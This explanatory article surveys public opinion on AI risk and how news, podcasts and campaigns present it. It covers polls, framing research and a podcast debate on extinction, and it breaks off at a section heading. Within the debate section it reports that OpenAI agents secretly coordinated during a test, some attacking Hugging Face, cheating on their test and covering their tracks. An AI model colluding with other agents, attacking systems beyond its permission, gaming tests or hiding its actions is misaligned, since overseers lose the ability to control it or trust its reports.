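# Public awareness of AI risk: what podcasts, news and campaigns change

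## What the public believes about the dangers of language models

Public awareness of AI risk is what people outside the AI industry know about the harm AI systems could do. Most of the current debate concerns large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text so that they can produce text themselves. Journalists, podcasters, video makers and campaign groups try to tell the public what might go wrong, and many hope that a better-informed public will make the technology safer. Pollsters, most of them American, have built up a large record of how worried people are.

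A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Nobody writes a complete set of rules for what the model will do, so its developers have to find out by testing it, and a test can miss the one situation in which things go badly.

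An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so it can act on computers as well as answer. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This can go on for hours with nobody watching. A reader may still ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent's error may send a payment to the wrong person or destroy a database.

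Researchers often sort the dangers by how the harm comes about. Misuse occurs when a person intends harm and a model makes it easier, for instance by writing fraudulent messages or finding weak points in a bank's software. Accidents and loss of control occur when a system does something that neither its developers nor its users wanted, and in the worst case people can no longer stop or correct it. Social and economic harms, such as job losses, wider inequality or people no longer making their own decisions, can occur even when every system works as its makers intended. Campaigners also argue about the scale and timing of harm. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from humanity. Present harms, such as fraud, job loss or harm to children who use chatbots, are already occurring or close at hand.

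### From a warning to less harm

People who publicise the dangers of language models to reduce them rely on a chain of events. Someone hears a warning (exposure) and accepts it (belief). That person then has to consider the danger important compared with other public issues, which pollsters call salience. If so, they may act on it by voting, writing to a legislator, joining a protest or dropping a product. Enough action, or the fear of it, may lead a government or company to make a decision. Finally, that decision has to make some harm less likely or smaller. A safety outcome is a change in law, enforcement or company practice that plausibly has this effect, so a change in opinion alone does not count.

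Some people drop out at each step between watching a video and writing to a legislator, and these losses multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a video reaches a million people and one in ten comes to believe its message. If one in ten of those believers starts to treat the danger as a leading issue, and one in ten of those writes to a legislator, the video produces a thousand letters, and legislators would still have to act for the law to change.

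Each step also depends on different things, so success at an early step is weak evidence of success at later ones. Belief depends a good deal on whether the audience trusts the messenger. Salience depends on what else is going on, and a war or a jump in food prices can make an issue less of a priority without changing what anyone believes about it. A decision depends on who is lobbying against it, and a law prevents little if nobody enforces it or it covers the wrong systems. Not every safety outcome requires all the steps, since an official may act on expert advice while most voters have never heard of the problem.

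In one poll, thinking that AI would probably end humanity had almost no bearing on whether a voter made it a priority. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% held the belief but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, against roughly 5% of everybody else, and rounding alone could account for the difference.

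Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs explain this by saying that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion could move fast once they do. They may be right, but it is also possible that some people tick "likely" without much thought, or that they do expect catastrophe and see nothing politicians could do about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

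### American opinion in autumn 2026

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 American adults between 9 and 13 October 2026. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% said that AI is bad for society and 42% that it is good, with 17% choosing "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". When asked about possible consequences, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it, 54% of greater economic inequality, and 33% of human extinction. The figure for extinction combines the answers "high" and "very high", according to UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese report on the same poll.

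The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers.

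CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger majority worried that people would use models to harm others. A Quinnipiac University poll found the same order when it made people choose between the two concerns. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing it.

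Polls consistently show that Americans, on balance, expect more bad than good from AI, want it to develop more slowly, and fear other people using AI somewhat more than AI acting alone. The level of worry they report varies widely, mostly because their questions differ.

### How wording moves the numbers

A Bulgarian poll shows most clearly how the form of a question affects the answer, because one firm put both versions to the same people. The research centre Trend interviewed 1,002 adults face to face between 12 and 18 October 2026 for the trade event AI Expo Bulgaria. As Nova reported in *76% от българите очакват изкуственият интелект да промени живота и работата им* (2026), 44% gave job loss as one of their biggest worries about AI. When the interviewers asked directly whether AI threatens employment over the next five years, 75% said yes. Sampling error cannot explain this 31-point gap,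 since both figures come from the same sample. The direct question also picked up milder opinions, as the 75% includes 42% who thought the threat affected mainly certain occupations and 33% who saw a serious danger to a large share of jobs.

American polls on human survival show a wider spread still.

| Pollster and date | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
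| ABC News, October 2026 | How great the risk of human extinction from AI was | 33% high |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI was likely | 27% likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Which two issues mattered most to them | 6% included AI |

People can readily express concern about any number of things at once. Quinnipiac asked only about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and nearly half of the 73% who were concerned were "somewhat" rather than "very" concerned. Rating the risk involves judging how great the danger is, but "high" has no fixed meaning. Someone may reasonably call a one-in-twenty chance of extinction high for such an outcome, and someone else may call it low. "Likely" comes closer to a probability, but none of these results is based on a numerical estimate, and a headline saying "a third of Americans expect extinction" would overstate any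 of them.

Rankings measure something different, because people who must choose between issues cannot call them all urgent. Blue Rose Research, an American firm, asked people which issue was the most important facing the country using maxdiff, a method in which participants see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important. In its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a March presentation with the climate coalition America Is All In, AI ranked about 30th of 40 issues, although it was rising faster than any other. Chapman University's Survey of American Fears, for which NORC questioned 1,221 adults in April, instead asked participants to rate how afraid they were of each item on a long list. It found that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, which ranked third, and 49.7% that it would harm the economy, which ranked seventh. The Greek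 outlet Stoxos, in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), presented this as AI's first entry into the top ten fears. But this was the first year the researchers had asked about AI specifically, so the result cannot show that fear of AI had risen.

The Blue Rose and Argument polls predate the warnings about rogue agents that filled the news in September. AI may rank higher now, but it has not reached the top. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported on 29 October, just before the congressional elections, that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. When Gallup asked Americans on 4–19 November to name the country's most important problem, about 20% named the cost of living or inflation and 16% the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

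Poll results depend as much on the answers offered as on the question. ABC's poll left almost nobody in the middle, with 57% on one side and 42% on the other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks Americans about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years, using a scale with a midpoint. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42% expected a negative impact and 17% a positive one, which leaves about four in ten with neither view. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reported that the negative share was 39% in June and July, statistically unchanged. The questions differ in other ways too, but some of ABC's 57% probably had mixed feelings and no middle answer to choose.

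The "too fast" answer seems to hold up better than the others when people can say they are unsure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included a "not sure" answer, which 16% chose. In that survey, 63% chose "too quickly", almost the same share as in AP-NORC's September poll, but only 21% chose "about the right pace" or "too slowly", compared with 35% in AP-NORC's. The polls were seven months apart, so this is only suggestive, but people who say AI is moving too fast seem to believe it, while some of those who choose "about right" seem to have no opinion.

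Support for a halt depends much more on how the question is worded. CBS News found in September that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. In mid-October, two firms polled 1,000 registered voters for the business channel CNBC. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports that 52% wanted a pause on advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, against 32% who wanted to carry on so as not to fall behind China. A temporary pause is easier to support than a permanent stop. The CNBC poll also set a pause against carrying on, whereas Quinnipiac let people choose to slow down. Campaigners and industry lobbyists could give opposite impressions by accurately quoting different polls.

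Poll results also depend on whose harm the question asks about. In ABC's poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American.

### Age, party and country

In most polls, young Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. ABC found that 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and the Associated Press reported more concern about AI's pace among people under 30 than among those over 60. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI had become less favorable most among young adults. The evidence on jobs conflicts. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% of Americans said AI would decrease the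 number of jobs, and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) adds that younger people were relatively less likely to say so. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March release with the same title as the September one, described Generation Z as the most pessimistic group about jobs.

People who use AI tend to worry less about it, but familiarity does not seem to be the main influence. In the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly users feared AI's effect on politics, against 55% of people who never use it, though this may be partly because fearful people avoid the tools. CBS suggests that young people worry less about jobs because they know the technology better. But in ABC's poll, young Americans are the most worried about AI's effect on society, even though they report more use and better understanding.

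Democrats worry more than Republicans, by a margin that varies with the subject. In ABC's figures, the gap was 16 points on extinction (40% against 24% seeing a high risk) and 30 points on inequality (66% against 36%). In the AP-NORC poll, it was 22 points on whether AI is developing too quickly, yet similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The summer topline from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) shows that majorities of both parties, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, say the government has done too little to regulate AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, which leaves worried voters without an obvious party to vote for. CBS, however, found in September that views did not closely follow age or party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about everything else.

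Most of these patterns come from the United States and may not hold elsewhere. The age pattern, for example, is reversed in Russia. Russian Field, a polling company, and the magazine Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% called the fears definitely or rather justified and 31% called them exaggerated. Agreement that the fears were justified rose steadily with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. The online sample missed older Russians who don't use the internet, but this seems unlikely to explain why agreement rose with age, since the older people it did reach were the more connected ones.

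In Bulgaria, only 15% named the loss of human control over important decisions among their main worries, well behind job loss and false information (24%). The Russian figure is about four times as high, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Russian pollsters named the fear and asked people to judge it, while the Bulgarian figure counts people who placed it among their biggest concerns. Many Bulgarians also wanted AI restricted: 36% wanted strict control even if it slowed progress, another 13% wanted bans on certain kinds of AI, and just 6% favoured the greatest possible freedom for innovation.

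### Worry and understanding

Awareness, strictly speaking, means having heard of a danger and being able to say roughly what it is. Pollsters have often measured worry but rarely this kind of understanding. The closest measure is people's rating of their own knowledge. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults, "How much do you feel you know about AI", and 14% said a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The figures for April 2025 were almost identical. The question was about AI in general, however, and a person who uses a chatbot every day may feel well informed without ever having considered what an agent with access to a company's network could do.

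A real test of public understanding would ask people to describe in their own words how a model might cause serious harm, and have independent readers grade the answers. No national poll from 2026 appears to have done this. Quinnipiac's question, which had people choose between human misuse and autonomous agents, comes a little closer, since only 12% offered no opinion, but recognising a distinction the pollster has just drawn is much easier than explaining it. ABC's most alarming figure, the 73% on hacking, does not separate the two, so a respondent could have been picturing a criminal using a chatbot or an agent that breaks into a system on its own.

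Interviews give a rough idea of the beliefs that may explain the percentages. Theusch, the truck driver, described exactly how AI might take his job, with self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, loading and unloading. But when he discussed AI as a threat to human life, he talked about *Terminator*.

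## How news, podcasts and video present the dangers

When Theusch wanted an example of AI threatening human life, he took it from a film. Hardly anyone has watched an AI agent break into a network, so people depend on others' accounts of such dangers, but they often see smaller failures themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, found that 53.3% of Americans had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up.

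### Where people get news, and where they hear about AI

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, runs a yearly survey of news habits. Nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets answered it online in January and February 2026, according to Press Gazette (2026). The institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news for the first time. 54% of people got news there, compared with 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. Individual creators who specialise in news reached 27%. Only 11% listened to news podcasts, but many podcasters now film their shows, so some of their audience is probably counted in the video figures.

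Podcasts may reach many people in the United States, but most of those people get the bulk of their news elsewhere. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 32% of adults at least sometimes got news from podcasts, up ten points from 2020. In the June poll reported in Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 11% said they often got news from podcasts, and in May 13% of the adults surveyed by Gallup put podcasts among their top three news sources. Only 6% prefer podcasts to every other news source, while 34% prefer television, according to Pew Research Center (2025).

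General news habits don't show where people learn about AI. Someone may follow elections on television and hear about AI from a colleague or a YouTube video. The polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults about AI directly between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists social media, traditional news media and science communicators as the leading sources. Except for the science communicators, this is close to the pattern for general news.

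The firm also tested people's knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI can already do. The 24% who got at least 12 right relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news, while everyone else relied mainly on social media and traditional news. High scorers were also more worried. Among them, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. These differences may not be due to the science communicators, because high scorers were also richer and better educated. The test itself probably accounts for some of the link between score and worry, because one correct answer was that AI can already deceive people, which is itself a reason to worry.

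People also misremember their habits, and some give the answer they think sounds best, as Amy Ross Arguedas, who worked on the Oxford survey, notes in the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026). Browsing records avoid these problems. The Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) used one month of purchased browsing data from 900 US adults who had agreed to tracking. About six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary in March 2025, but visits to in-depth content about AI were relatively rare. The records predate the incidents of 2026, though, and leave out television and conversation.

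### Which dangers the news covers

Agenda-setting is people's tendency to consider an issue important when the news covers it heavily. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in 1972, after comparing the issues that news outlets emphasised in the 1968 US presidential campaign with those that 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought most important. The two lists matched closely, though this could have been because editors were following the public. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues later showed volunteers edited newscasts over several days, and viewers generally gave more weight to the problems the researchers had added stories about.

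The best evidence on AI covers only the media's half of this process. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched a database of online news for 40 AI-related keywords, covering English-language outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa from January 2022 to October 2024. After removing aggregators and press-release sites, they had 178,172 links and could download 31,252 articles. A language model, GPT-4o, selected the 20,935 articles that described some effect of AI, then summarised the negative effects and sorted them into the categories of a risk catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers labelled 300 articles by hand to check how well the model selected articles, and it scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

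Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include job losses, inequality and energy use, received the most coverage, although their share was much smaller in Israeli and Indian outlets than in those from the other four countries. Risks from the way people use AI, such as relying on it too heavily, received less coverage. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm.

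This resembles the partisan pattern in ABC's poll, where the parties differed far more on inequality than on extinction. Each side may have learned what to fear from the news, or editors may be writing for readers who already care about inequality or crime. A count of articles can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample is also lopsided, since more than four-fifths of the links led to missing pages or articles behind paywalls and sign-up screens, and it ends before AI agents became a major news story. Agenda-setting very likely applies to AI as it does to other issues, but Allaham and colleagues did not compare the coverage with what readers thought.

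Framing affects how people think about an issue once it has their attention. In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports on the same Ku Klux Klan rally. Students whose report framed the rally as a matter of free speech were more willing to tolerate it than those whose report framed it as a threat to public order.

The evidence on AI news is weaker, though experiments with short messages have tested some wordings directly. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative American panel before the release of ChatGPT. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. They may have got these ideas from the news, or people who already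 had opinions about technology may have been keener to read about it. More surprisingly, Eom and colleagues found that Americans who paid attention to stories about the ethics and politics of new technology were more supportive of AI research and of funding for it. The cause is unclear here too, but the result at least counts against the simple idea that critical coverage turns its regular readers against AI.

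In a larger study of how AI is framed, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans used software to group millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 by topic. They then discussed the topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public subject. They found three recurring debates. The debate about method is over whether engineers design what an AI system can do or its abilities emerge as developers add data and computing power. The debate about mind is over whether the system is a passive tool or something more like a person. The moral debate is largely about whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

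People's positions in these debates affect whom they blame, and the interviewees used frames to deal with difficulties such as assigning responsibility. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, people who see it as a tool would blame the company that sold it or the person who used it, while people who see it as something like a mind might also blame the chatbot. But Anthis and colleagues interviewed people who work with AI, so their study is better evidence of which frames are in use than of what ordinary viewers take from them.

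### Who gets to speak

A podcast host sets the agenda mainly by choosing guests. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose host, a computer scientist, talks at length with researchers and technology executives. A group of language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI from the interviews, along with the premises supporting them, and two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The table shows the three subjects that the researchers examined most closely. Its last column gives the share of optimist–pessimist pairings in which the two conclusions contradict each other.

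| Subject | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral | Pairs that truly conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 16 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 18 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 33 | 25.7% |

A regular listener to Fridman's podcast would have heard somewhat more pessimism than optimism about extinction, but nearly twice as much optimism as pessimism about jobs. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so his guests were more optimistic than the public on this subject. The figures count each conclusion separately, so a guest who reached ten conclusions is counted ten times.

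The last column matters more for following the argument. An optimist and a pessimist can often both be right about jobs, because one may be talking about new kinds of work and the other about people who lose their current jobs, but they usually can't both be right about existential risk. Even there, they seldom disagreed about present facts and mostly disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, argued on the show that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that keeping a superintelligence safe would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of errors for a century or more, with no second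 chance after a failure. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its mistakes, which a listener can't settle by checking facts.

Pairing guests with opposing views can also mislead people about how common each view is. In a 2016 study by the psychologist Derek Koehler, participants read a comment from each side on issues where economists largely agree. They judged the experts to be more divided than they were, even though he had told them how many experts took each position. Experts agree less about AI, but hearing one guest from each extreme still doesn't tell listeners how many experts hold views in between. Applying Koehler's findings to AI guests is an inference, and Koçak and colleagues did not study listeners.

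General-interest shows reach people who weren't looking for information about AI. Joe Rogan, an American comedian, and Steven Bartlett, the British entrepreneur behind *The Diary of a CEO*, interview athletes, doctors and politicians as well as AI researchers. Neither host is an AI specialist, so they may not challenge a guest's technical claims. The same guests also appear on several shows. Yampolskiy, for example, has appeared with Fridman, Rogan and Bartlett, so someone who follows all three may overestimate how many experts share his opinion.

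Technical interviewers have smaller audiences and ask harder questions. In *AI optimism vs. anxiety*, a newspaper column comparing such shows, Tom Cronin reports that Dwarkesh Patel is praised for his preparation and tough questions, and is widely watched in Silicon Valley. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has a podcast with interviews that last several hours, many of them about preventing catastrophes. On AXRP (the AI X-risk Research Podcast), Daniel Filan asks researchers to explain particular papers, and newcomers would struggle to follow much of the discussion.

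Other hosts argue for a position. Liron Shapira started *Doom Debates* because he thinks AI may well kill everyone, and he invites people who disagree to debate him. Peter Diamandis of *Moonshots* is, in Cronin's words, "a self-described cheerleader" who expects an age of abundance. Ed Zitron of *Better Offline* predicts the AI boom will prove to be a bubble, and Paris Marx of *Tech Won't Save Us* considers the industry's leaders greedy and reckless. Tristan Harris of *Your Undivided Attention* is more moderate. He warns about AI's effects on warfare, learning and relationships but doesn't oppose the technology.

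The hosts of these shows disagree about how powerful AI will become as well as whether to fear it, so their views don't fit on a single scale from hopeful to fearful. Shapira and Diamandis both expect extremely powerful AI but disagree about what it will do. Zitron doubts that today's models will lead to such AI, yet he distrusts the companies at least as much as Shapira does. The attacks on the AI industry in *Doom Debates* and *Better Offline* therefore rest on nearly opposite beliefs about its products.

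Regular listeners may also come to trust a host they feel they know. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called this one-sided friendship para-social interaction, with television presenters as their main example. In 2026, the Reuters Institute found that people in general rated traditional outlets above creators for trustworthiness and impartiality, but those who got news from creators preferred creators on every quality in the survey. Familiarity may have produced that trust, or people may follow creators they already like. Extending this finding to warnings about AI is an inference, but a plausible one in the United States, where only 25% trust the news most of the time.

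### Clips and recommendations

Podcasters and their fans post striking moments from long interviews on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and many people who know an interview have seen only a minute of it. The Reuters Institute found that the news videos people watch on TikTok are mostly under two minutes long, while YouTube audiences watch everything from short clips to full programmes.

Arguments about AI suffer when interviews are cut into clips because they have many parts. In the Fridman interviews, a typical conclusion rested on five premises, and for 76% of conclusions the speaker left at least one premise unsaid even with hours to talk. A clip of LeCun calling the dangers manageable would probably omit the spam-filter comparison, which gives viewers their best chance of judging whether he is right. Pessimists on the show used slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists (5.85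 against 5.47), so cutting might damage their case a little more, though a frightening conclusion may need less support to hold someone's attention. Koçak and colleagues analysed whole interviews, so we can only guess how clips affect beliefs about AI. An experiment could partly answer this by showing some people the interview and others the clip, then asking both groups what the guest had claimed.

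Recommendation systems determine who sees the clip. They fill each user's feed with what they predict will keep that person watching, so a user may see a warning about AI without searching for one. Most people on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok told the Reuters researchers that they generally see news there only when they are online for other reasons. A platform's owner can also change what everyone sees. Meta announced in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook, and the share of people getting news there then rose after years of decline. The Reuters researchers think the two are probably connected. This is fair evidence that platforms influence how much news people see, but it doesn't show whether their systems favour alarming videos about AI over reassuring ones.

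### Two hours on *The Diary of a CEO*

On 17 September 2026 Bartlett released a debate of more than two hours on whether AI could wipe out humanity. The Argentine outlet Infobae reported that it had 1.6 million YouTube views in under a day. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, prompted the debate. Coxon had written that people building AI seriously believe it could kill everyone before the decade ends. A current Anthropic employee had agreed, putting the chance above 10% within ten years.

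Bartlett asked his four guests to each put their probability of extinction in an envelope. Yampolskiy called extinction "a guarantee" if anyone builds a general superintelligence, meaning a system better than any human at every mental task. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety centre in California, wrote "much more" than 10%. Zitron put zero, because he doesn't think language models lead to superintelligence. Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher, wrote approximately zero, "a rounding error".

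The four agreed on more than their envelopes suggest. They all accepted that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents had secretly coordinated during a cybersecurity test and that about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Soares described agents that had cheated on their test and then tried to cover their tracks. Zitron accepted the events but objected to making AI the subject of the sentence, because companies with hundreds of billions of dollars of infrastructure had set the agents running. He compared it to a chimpanzee with a gun. Anthis and colleagues found the same debate over mind in newspapers. Both descriptions fit the same facts. Zitron then told the two men most worried about extinction that they all agreed the companies were behaving recklessly.

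McAfee conceded that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing the agents, and that people, including him, had underestimated AI's progress for years. He still opposed slowing down, arguing that delay also leads to deaths. He cited 40,000 road deaths a year and said that self-driving cars would prevent at least 90% of them. He said he would support regulation if an AI took over Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco and ran people over for a week or a month while nobody could switch it off.

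An attentive listener would have learned about a serious incident, heard a real argument against delay, and found that people want to restrain AI companies for different reasons. The three guests who wanted restraint also proposed different remedies. Zitron would cut the labs' computing power and start arresting people, Soares wants a global treaty to monitor large training runs, and Yampolskiy would ban general superintelligence but keep systems built for single tasks.

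Two of the debate's guests put the risk far above most people's estimates and two put it at or near zero, so no one represented researchers who think the chance is, for example, 3%. No one from OpenAI was there to answer for the July attack. A programme about extinction also leaves little time for the harms AI is already causing, which more listeners are likely to encounter.

The envelopes caused a subtler problem. A single probability of extinction is found by multiplying at least two estimates, the chance that someone builds a superintelligence and the chance that it would then kill everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that one guest puts these chances at 90% and 10%, while another puts them at 10% and 90%. Both would write 9%, although the first ought to care most about making such a system safe and the second about making sure nobody builds one.

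The two most extreme answers on the show are hard to compare because they make opposite assumptions about whether superintelligence will be built. Yampolskiy's "guarantee" applies only if someone builds one, while Zitron's zero rests on his belief that language models won't produce one. Each could accept the other's reasoning without contradicting himself, so their main disagreement may have been about where today's technology leads, a question that also divided Fridman's guests. A clip that showed only "a guarantee" and "zero" would leave out these assumptions.

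Bartlett asked for the numbers again at the end, and Zitron raised his to 1%. Infobae presents this as the only estimate that changed in two hours. But Zitron explained that he was thinking of human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, not of machines with a will of their own. He seems to have answered a different question the second time, so the change is poor evidence that anyone had persuaded him.

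### Errors, access and money

AI coverage sometimes misleads by being unclear about what a number refers to. The technology news site The Decoder covered the Oxford survey in *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The article's summary says that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news while "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, nine in ten of whom don't use chatbots for news, but most readers would take it to mean that 96% of chatbot users never check. Among people who do use chatbots for news, the Reuters Institute found that 42% say they always or often click through. The two figures agree, since 42% of a tenth of the population is about 4%. The article explains this, but under a heading that claims almost nobody clicks through. The Greek report about AI entering Americans' top ten fears made a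 similar mistake. Both errors made the news sound worse than it was, though two examples can't establish how common such errors are.

Reporters also rely heavily on the companies they cover for information. The public knows the details of the July attack largely because OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and METR, an independent organisation, reviewed the agents' records. Journalists have no other way to see what happened inside a company's test system, and have to hope the company discloses embarrassing facts. Harm outside the laboratory is easier to investigate. Allaham and colleagues credit reporters with helping to expose the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which algorithms wrongly marked families as possible fraudsters, and flaws in software that American courts used to predict reoffending. News coverage may therefore be more independent on present harms than on dangers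 inside the most advanced systems.

Interviewers need access too. Fridman's guests have included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Cronin notes approvingly that he rarely interrupts or disputes what they say. A host who wants a chief executive to come back has a reason to be gentle. But Patel asks tougher questions and still attracts leading researchers and executives, so being gentle isn't always necessary to get access.

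Some shows have a direct financial interest in AI. Two regular panellists on *Moonshots* are technology investors, and Cronin finds the programme sceptical of government regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produce their own podcasts, as does Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Listeners can allow for this when the owner's name is in the title, but they may not know what a panellist has invested in.

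Some money for AI coverage also comes from people who want the public to worry more. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms. Its backers have included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that is also a leading funder of research on catastrophic AI risk and has supported 80,000 Hours. This funds specialist reporting that newsrooms might not otherwise be able to afford, but it also gives critics grounds to suspect that the funder's priorities influence which stories get written. To test this, researchers would have to compare how funded and unfunded reporters covered the same events.

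Campaigners also supply some of the statistics. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, announced the Bryson Gillette survey's results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Before asking about superhuman AI, the interviewers told people that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also mentioned that supporters expect enormous benefits, so the introduction wasn't one-sided, but after it people were no longer giving the opinion they had held beforehand.

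AI chatbots are the newest source of news and have the plainest conflict of interest. Worldwide, 10% of people now get news from them each week, according to the Reuters Institute, and the most popular use is asking follow-up questions about a story. Someone who hears a warning on a podcast and asks ChatGPT whether it is true is consulting a product made by one of the companies under discussion. The Decoder reports that chatbots also tend to agree with what the user already believes. If so, a worried person and a relaxed one could both come away reassured that they were right. The effect on public opinion is probably small for now, since only 1% call chatbots their main source of news.

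## The case for warning everyone about extinction

Nate Soares, the guest who wrote "much more" than 10% on *The Diary of a CEO*, thinks that people who worry about AI usually tell the public less than they believe. In September 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, with "it" referring to superintelligence. Liron Shapira of *Doom Debates* also wants the public to hear that advanced AI could kill everyone, as do three campaign groups: ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs legislators; PauseAI, a volunteer movement active in more than 15 countries; and the Future of Life Institute, best known for its open letters.

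Their case runs roughly like this:

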